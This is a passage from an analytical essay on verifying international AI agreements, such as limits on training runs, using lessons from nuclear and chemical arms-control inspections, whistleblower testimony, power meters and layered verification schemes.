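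Insiders can also lie. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball falsely claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, and Colin Powell presented the claim to the UN Security Council in 2003. American analysts had relied mainly on German summaries of his interviews and could not question him properly. An agency verifying an AI agreement should therefore have its own staff interview a source more than once, with an engineer present.

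Refusing an interview is weak evidence of guilt. By early March 2003, UN inspectors had asked 38 Iraqis for private interviews, and ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms. Iraq turned out to have no weapons stockpile, but its scientists had good reason to fear their government. AI researchers may also fear prosecution or losing their shares, so a treaty would have to override company confidentiality agreements, and state secrecy laws where they cover the declared work.

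Documents need the same care. In March 2003 the IAEA exposed forged letters about a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. One carried the name of a minister who had left office years earlier. A forger using AI would be less likely to make that mistake, and could add hundreds of consistent emails and meeting notes. In 2021 Gamberini warned in *Arms Control in Today's (Dis)Information Environment* that deepfakes and falsified data would make disinformation campaigns harder to detect.

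Some emails carry a signature from the sender's mail server, which shows that the message passed through the company's system. An agency can check the signature if the source supplies the original file. But internal messages may have no signature, and a company could publish its old signing keys, which would let anyone forge signed emails that appear to be from its past.

The agency should therefore look for records that neither the source nor the host could easily have altered. Suppose an engineer says that a secret run in one hall stopped for six hours on 11 March because a pump failed, and a sealed power meter shows a drop that day. If such drops happen on two days a month, someone guessing the date would match one about one time in 15. If the agency had thought the story 10% likely, the match would raise this to about 63%.

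That figure holds only if a liar would have to guess. A real employee who made up the secret run would still know about the failed pump. A host could also send a false whistleblower with accurate details to trick the agency into making an embarrassing accusation. The agency also needs a detail that would be true only if the forbidden work took place, such as network traffic the declared job couldn't have produced. A second witness helps if the two haven't spoken and can answer questions they wouldn't have thought to rehearse.

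### Protecting the source

Details that confirm an insider's account can also reveal the insider's identity. In 1986 the technician Mordechai Vanunu gave a British newspaper photographs from inside Israel's nuclear weapons site, and a physicist questioned him to check his account. Israeli agents abducted him before the story appeared, and he spent 18 years in prison.

The OPCW refuses to confirm or deny whom it has interviewed. It does not share witnesses' blood samples with the accused state, because the samples could identify the witnesses. During the second Douma investigation, it also avoided approaching potential witnesses when it thought contact would endanger them. An AI agency could also interview employees at random. If it questions 60 employees a month in private, for half an hour each, a manager can't tell which ones said something useful.

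Inspections can also expose a source. Suppose a host has cheated in one of its 40 halls and thinks there is a 5% chance that someone has told the agency. If the agency normally inspects four random halls a month but goes straight to the right hall after a tip, a visit to that hall is ten times as likely with a tip as without one. After such a visit, the host should raise its estimate of the chance that there is an informer to about 34%. If the agency normally inspects 20 halls a month, the estimate should rise only to about 10%. Frequent random inspections therefore help protect sources as well as catch cheating.

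Where it can, the agency should use the testimony only to find other evidence, and base its public case on that evidence. If it has to quote a source, it should leave out anything that only a few people knew.

### Possible remedies

Interim findings can correct early errors. Three months after the Douma attack, the OPCW reported possible signs of chlorine and no evidence of sarin, according to al-bab's *OPCW finds possible use of chlorine, no evidence of sarin, in Douma* (2018). Laboratories had by then tested less than a quarter of the samples. An AI agency could publish basic facts within days, such as which seals were broken, and state which tests remained. But early reports also give critics more to attack. Four of the six documents WikiLeaks posted concerned the drafting of the OPCW's interim report. An AI agency should therefore explain any later change in its conclusions.

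Before making an accusation, a government could also prepare a version of its evidence that it is willing to declassify. It could publish a hash of the full secret file at the same time, so that it can later show the file hasn't changed. Evidence from shared sensors is better still, because both sides already have it and neither has to reveal a spy.

Splitting samples lets the accused state run its own tests. Syria was entitled to a share of each environmental sample from Douma, but the rules did not specify when or where to divide them. Russia complained that the samples were divided months later, in the Netherlands. A treaty should fix the time and place, and require a third portion to be kept sealed for a neutral laboratory. For AI, the equivalent would be to send identical copies of meter readings and network hashes to each government on the same day.

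Published methods would let outsiders repeat the analysis. Syria asked for the three outside engineering reports on Douma with the names removed, and the OPCW's written reply did not offer them. If the OPCW had released the calculations, independent engineers could have compared them with Henderson's much sooner, though Syria might still not have been satisfied. An AI agency should publish its tests and error rates in advance, but keep secret which halls and training segments it will check until the host has committed to its records.

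The OPCW could also have attached Henderson's assessment to its report, with an explanation of why the team disagreed. If staff had a formal right to dissent, governments could press their nationals among them to object to every unwelcome finding. But dissenters would have to give written reasons that other experts could test, which is easier to deal with than a leak followed by weeks of rumours.

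Stewart proposes that inspectors explain their work, admit mistakes and build ties with experts in other countries, as her centre at Sandia does. If American and Chinese engineers tested power meters together, they would at least agree on how the meters can fail before any reading was disputed.

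## How much access and uncertainty states will accept

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive UN inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think Iraq was worried about what else the inspectors would see. The United States was trying to organise the overthrow of Saddam Hussein, and an inspector who could enter any building at short notice might also learn who guarded him and how his security services communicated. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications.

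Iraq's obstruction meant that inspectors could never clear it. Iraq had hidden its earlier weapons work so well that American analysts expected to find no direct evidence of current programmes even if they existed. Finding nothing was therefore only weak evidence that there were none (a likelihood ratio close to 1), and the suspicion lasted until the United States invaded in 2003. After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about showing Iran how weak Iraq was than about the American response. If so, he refused access because of what it would reveal to Iran, even though Iran wasn't the state demanding it.

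### Two limits on access

Coe and Vaynman argue that a workable arms control deal needs monitoring close enough to deter the host from cheating, without revealing so much that the monitor would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. Fear of secret cheating can't by itself explain why arms control is rare, because a host could dispel that fear by letting the monitor inspect.

In their model, the host can secretly try to arm in each period, at some cost and with some chance of success. If the monitor finds out, the host loses the benefits of the deal. Leaving aside the model's discount on future gains, the host complies if

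chance of exposure × value of the deal ≥ chance of success × gain from success − cost of arming.

Suppose the deal is worth 10 to the host, arming costs 1, and success would gain it 40. If arming has a 10% chance of success in each period, the right-hand side is 3 (10% of 40, minus 1). The model assumes that a successful programme reveals itself, so the host is exposed if it succeeds or if the monitor catches a failed attempt. The monitor then needs at least a 22% chance of detecting an attempt. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, the monitor needs at least a 63% chance.

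Satellites and spies may provide the required chance of detection without inspectors. Otherwise the host has to grant access, and the second requirement limits how much. Suppose access that gave more than a 50% chance of detection would reveal so much that the monitor would prefer to attack or race. A deal would then be possible in the slower case, at any chance of detection between 22% and 50%, but not in the faster case. Without such a limit, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

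Two of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. The first is that success will become apparent, which it might not if a state trains an AI system in secret and uses it quietly for months. The second is that a compliant host never triggers an alarm. Forged evidence can trigger one, and a host that may be punished anyway has less reason to comply.

Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off between the world wars. Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it couldn't otherwise be sure that Germany was staying weak. The most successful agreement of the period limited large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. Earlier scholars put more of the blame on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks have so much influence only because the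 trade-off is usually severe. But a later dispute over nuclear tests suggests that hawks can block a deal even when the host is willing to allow access.

### Where AI data centres fall on the scale

The trade-off is more severe for some technologies than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe ask how a technology's civilian uses affect the prospects for arms control. *Proving the Negative* (2026), by Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, retells their comparison of missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, fixed and distinctive. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the surrounding factory may hold many commercial secrets. A monitor therefore has to inspect the fermenter more closely, which exposes more information unrelated to weapons.

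Daley places AI data centres between the two. A large data centre is nearly as easy to spot from outside as a silo, but the same chips may serve a chatbot, an intelligence agency and a military planner. Checking what the chips did could show a rival how quickly the host state can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

Where an agreement falls on this scale also depends on the rule being verified. Counting chips is close to the missile end, and finding out what they computed is closer to the fermenter end. Limits on research into better training methods are even harder to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers using financial intelligence to track chip rentals and hiring, and interviewing researchers and people close to them. Few governments would welcome a rival gathering that intelligence or conducting those interviews.

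A host can ease the trade-off by keeping its secrets away from the sites being inspected. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less threatening at civilian sites with no role in security. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford University-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites as good practice. A treaty could reward this separation by allowing lighter inspections at data centres that do no military work, though the monitor would also have to verify that they do none.

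### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban needed on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven.

Neither side based its number on seismology. Suppose there were 50 unexplained tremors in a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors chose which to visit at random. Three inspections would have a 28% chance of reaching at least one test, and seven would have a 55% chance. A seismologist could calculate those chances but couldn't say whether either was high enough. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so agreeing on a number between three and seven might not have saved the ban. The treaty they signed that August didn't ban underground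 tests.

A longer dispute concerned the muffling of explosions in large underground cavities. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, explains that muffling could work, but its usefulness to a cheat depended on the geology, how hard the cavity was to dig and whether radioactive gas would leak out. Opponents of a full ban assumed the best conditions for the cheat and treated any remaining risk as a reason to reject it. Supporters stressed how hard the method was to carry out and what a cheat would lose if caught. Both sides made technical claims, but the physics didn't determine how much risk to accept.

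Supporters and opponents of a treaty could have the same argument about hidden data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on a single published analysis for its estimate that monitors can detect facilities with computing power equal to 10,000 H100 chips. Opponents could object that smaller facilities might go undetected. Supporters could reply, as the paper does, that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have abilities they don't disclose.

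### One measurement error, two verdicts

American administrations disagreed about whether the same uncertainty was acceptable in verifying the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the United States could measure Soviet tests to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Nixon and Ford administrations considered this good enough because a few tests slightly over the limit would bring little military advantage, but the Reagan administration considered it inadequate.

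A 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 kilotons or less, though a Pentagon witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 might really be 300. Because the error was random, a country that cheated couldn't choose its direction and ran an equal risk of its test appearing to exceed 600 kilotons.

Seismic estimates also had a systematic error. The hot rock beneath the Nevada test site weakens seismic waves, so a formula based on Nevada tests overestimates explosions elsewhere. In 1965 it gave an estimate of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska. The Air Force's scientific panel admitted in 1977 that estimates of Soviet tests needed correcting, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations, but with the best correction, the spread of measurements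 was consistent with full compliance.

Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the officials judging whether a test ban was verifiable didn't want one. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that supported a ban, but Congress's technology office also found the accusations technically unfounded. In 1987 the Soviet Union seemed willing to accept 12 American seismic stations on its territory, but the White House rejected the plan while complaining that it lacked data from Soviet territory. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off doesn't easily explain this, because the monitor declined access that the host seemed willing to give.

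### Daley's feedback loop

In August 2026 Daley argued that these familiar problems reinforce each other in AI. His test case is a US-China agreement that would require each side to declare in advance any training run above a set size. A host that fears spying restricts what it reveals, which leaves the monitor less certain. Domestic opponents use that uncertainty to demand stronger proof, which requires more access and makes the host more afraid of spying.

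Better AI detection tools might make a host state less willing to sign an agreement, because software that finds a forbidden training run can also extract other secrets from treaty data. For example, a monitor could combine chip reports with power use, job advertisements and satellite images to estimate when a laboratory will finish its next model. The host also has to consider what future AI could infer from data the monitor stores today.

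Each step is plausible, and most of them occurred in the older cases, but Daley doesn't show that the loop would keep going. It would stop if each new demand were smaller than the last, or if a government accepted the remaining doubt, as Nixon's did. It is most likely to continue where influential people oppose any deal. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, emphasise how much AI can strengthen a state, and a more accurate power meter probably wouldn't change their minds.

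Daley also proposes testing objections before politicians use them to attack an agreement. A panel that both sides trusted would agree on which kinds of cheating to consider, try them against the monitoring system, and publish the error rates without revealing how to evade detection. A senator could still reject a 10% chance of missing a violation, but would find it harder to claim that the chance was unknown. The panel would also have to measure how long detection takes, because catching a forbidden run after the host has trained and copied the model is too late to serve as a warning.

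### Separating the check from the secret

Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is for treaty equipment to separate the answer to the compliance question from all other information. The host should also be able to verify what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. He considers this approach unproven for advanced AI computing against a hostile state.

One precedent from arms control is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. The two were similar enough that a canister for one might conceal the other, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons outside the canister. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes this method and notes that there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI in advance. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and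 Electric Cryptography* (2026) reports a working instrument that filters and counts neutron signals without digital logic or software, so neither side has to worry about hidden code in the signal path.

How much a monitor learns about an AI data centre depends as much on the questions it can ask as on its equipment. A meter that reports once a month whether the data centre stayed below an agreed limit gives the monitor 12 yes-or-no answers a year. Hourly readings from the same meter would give it 8,760 numbers, enough to show when big jobs started, crashed and resumed. Even yes-or-no answers reveal a lot if the monitor can choose the limit each time. By halving the remaining range with each question, it could find the size of a run to within about a thousandth of the original range in ten questions. The treaty should therefore fix the questions in advance.

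*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* applies this idea to recomputation by letting information out only in a controlled form. Daley also cites research on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks. He cautions that success on those tasks doesn't show that information could be filtered reliably for a whole treaty against a state adversary.

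Some questions are hard to reduce to a calculation. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers claims that depend on expert judgement, such as whether an employee's medical records show fitness for work. It examines whether someone could check such a claim without learning about the records. It also notes that earlier research found limits on short proofs of this kind even when privacy isn't a concern. Deciding whether an experiment counts as dangerous AI research would also require judgement, so filtering should be easier for limits on computing than for limits on research.

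*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have its technical body pass all its information, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Each government could then check the evidence itself, which would help if it suspected forgery or distrusted the body. But a government hosting inspectors would have to assume that everything they saw would reach its rival's intelligence agencies.

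### Six layers of evidence

Verification doesn't have to rely on a single check. In 2025, Baker and colleagues proposed six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Each layer, if fully developed, is meant to test whether the host's declared work is genuine and allowed, whether known data centres did any undeclared work, and whether there are hidden data centres.

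| Layer | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Could show most about what the chips did | Relies on suppliers that one side may distrust |
| Network taps | Some versions fit existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Fit existing chips | Probably need a trusted facility to check the declared work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Need no new technology | Depend on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
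| Interviews with staff | Familiar from other treaties | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | A state may need no permission | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

States can't yet rely on the first three, because a determined state could probably evade them until researchers solve many technical problems. The last three could start much sooner, but nobody knows how often they would detect cheating.

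The argument for layering checks is partly arithmetic. If three independent checks each catch half of all violations, all three will miss a violation 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), so together they catch 87.5%. Six such checks would catch about 98%.

Adding checks helps less when one forgery can defeat all of them. Suppose a false job log defeats every check in 30% of violations, and each check misses half of all violations, including those. If the checks otherwise fail independently, three together catch 68% of violations and six catch only 70%. If every miss came from the same forged log, six checks would catch 50%, the same as one.

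Baker and colleagues call their verification layers *largely* independent, but some have an obvious shared weakness. Network taps and power meters may both need a trusted facility to compare their data with the declared work, so a rigged facility could undermine both. Whistleblowing and interviews rely on the same staff, so a host could defeat both by telling very few people about a secret project. Adding a third kind of sensor would therefore help less than adding a facility built by the other side or a source with no connection to the project.

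The seismologists faced the same limit. Van der Vink and Paine calculate that combining three independent kinds of seismic measurement would have reduced the random error from a factor of two to a factor of 1.5. But only a test of known size at the Soviet site could have removed an error that affected all three in the same way.

More checks also mean more false alarms. If each of six independent layers wrongly flags 2% of compliant hosts, about 11% of those hosts will face at least one alarm. Acting only when at least two layers raise an alarm would cut this to 0.6% but lower the detection rate from 98% to 89%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed violation is compared with a false accusation, which is again a political judgement.

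### What could be ready within a few years

Harack and colleagues estimate which agreements states could verify today and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing AI chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
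| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules on computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Some researchers think states could verify rules for data centres within a few years, even under deliberately difficult assumptions: that developers can spread training over many small data centres, that better methods quickly make a given amount of computing more powerful, and that even secret military uses may have to follow the rules. One scheme needs simple verification devices in the data centres being verified, plus a separate data centre, checked by both sides, for confidential tests. Weapons are harder to verify because they are mobile and armies won't let rivals examine them closely.

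The two reports broadly agree that rules on data centres can't be verified with confidence today but could be later. Their agreement counts for less because Miles Brundage, who leads a research institute on AI verification, co-wrote both. The Oxford group's estimate also depends on an effort that has barely started, and a design can look stronger than it is when nobody has tried to break it.

Governments could start with physical inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates these as deployable now, but cites an assessment that the most demanding audits are not yet feasible. Those audits combine surprise visits with hardware tests and continuous monitoring. Uppsala University (2026) recommends making continuous monitoring the main tool and sending inspectors to investigate anomalies. That would also reduce how often foreigners enter sensitive buildings. Inspectors would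 still need to make some random visits, because a clever host would avoid creating anomalies.

The US-China incident channel is closest to the emergency agreements in the table, which Harack and colleagues consider unverifiable today. If one side doesn't report an incident, the other may not be able to tell that there was one.

### Joint experiments

In 1976, seismologists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in Geneva as the Group of Scientific Experts. Over two decades they designed and tested methods of exchanging seismic data that the 1996 test-ban treaty used. They could begin without political trust between their governments, which remained deeply suspicious of each other for most of that time. But the scientists couldn't produce a treaty on their own, and it came only after the Cold War ended.

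Private groups sometimes moved faster than governments. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to install three temporary seismic stations around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Two years later, a consortium of American universities, the US Geological Survey and the academy set up a joint programme, with plans for about 20 stations in the Soviet Union and a similar number sending data from the United States.

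The best-known government experiment was the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. The United States wanted to use CORRTEX, which uses a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens shows the size of the explosion. At the Nevada test, CORRTEX reportedly measured 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit of 150. Soviet seismic instruments, which American officials had dismissed as unreliable, measured 140. The State Department said the test was within the limit.

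The readings were compatible, since CORRTEX could be wrong by about 30%. But the same reading from a Soviet test might have led to another accusation of cheating. In this case neither side wanted a quarrel, and both saw that the instrument the Americans favoured could make a compliant host look guilty. The two governments went on to agree on new verification rules, and the US Senate approved the threshold treaty in 1990.

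States can also use joint research to delay. CORRTEX needs a hole near a planned explosion, so it cannot detect secret tests. A Pentagon official wrote soon after leaving the Reagan administration that some colleagues saw this as an advantage, because time spent on CORRTEX would delay a complete test ban. A US-China programme that spent three years perfecting a chip counter could put off harder questions about what the chips are used for. Such a delay would be easier to see if the programme set dates for publishing results and tested its equipment against an agreed list of violations.

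Shih and colleagues discuss how to do research on AI verification that both countries can trust. Daley wants short rounds of testing, perhaps starting with separate national exercises or unofficial groups, because 20 years would be too long to wait for AI verification. A first round could use old chips and a model whose weights are already public, so neither country would have to reveal a current model. Engineers from each country would try to hide a training run from the other country's taps and meters, then explain how they did it.

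### Whether trust has to come first

The test-ban experience suggests that rivals can work on verification before they trust each other. One reason, according to Coe and Vaynman's model, is that good enough monitoring makes cheating unattractive even to a state that would otherwise cheat. But the parties do need an interest in the deal beforehand. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that, for nuclear weapons, adversaries have to be open to an agreement in principle before it is worth working out how to enforce one, and it expresses doubt that they are today.

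That openness can appear suddenly. Vaynman argues in her 2026 book, as summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, that the uncertainty created by a new leader or domestic unrest can make arms control possible between enemies. The rapid progress on monitoring Soviet nuclear tests followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985. The seismologists already had methods when he was ready to use them, which is a good reason to test equipment for verifying AI agreements even while an agreement looks unlikely.

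Experience of working together doesn't guarantee that a verification regime will last. The United States and Russia had inspected each other's nuclear forces for decades, but when New START expired on 5 February 2026, they lost the last binding transparency rules for their strategic weapons, as Rakotoarimanga (2026) notes in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*.

American and Chinese nuclear laboratories worked together in the 1990s on safeguarding nuclear material and held a joint demonstration in Beijing in 1998. The programme ended after a congressional report in 1999 accused China of stealing American nuclear secrets. Export rules can also stop joint work. In 1979 the United States proposed putting an American seismic station in the Soviet city of Obninsk, and Moscow accepted a few months later. By then Washington had restricted technology exports over the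 Soviet intervention in Afghanistan, and it decided it couldn't supply the equipment. A joint programme on AI verification would need an export licence for its test chips, or a laboratory in a third country, before the first experiment.
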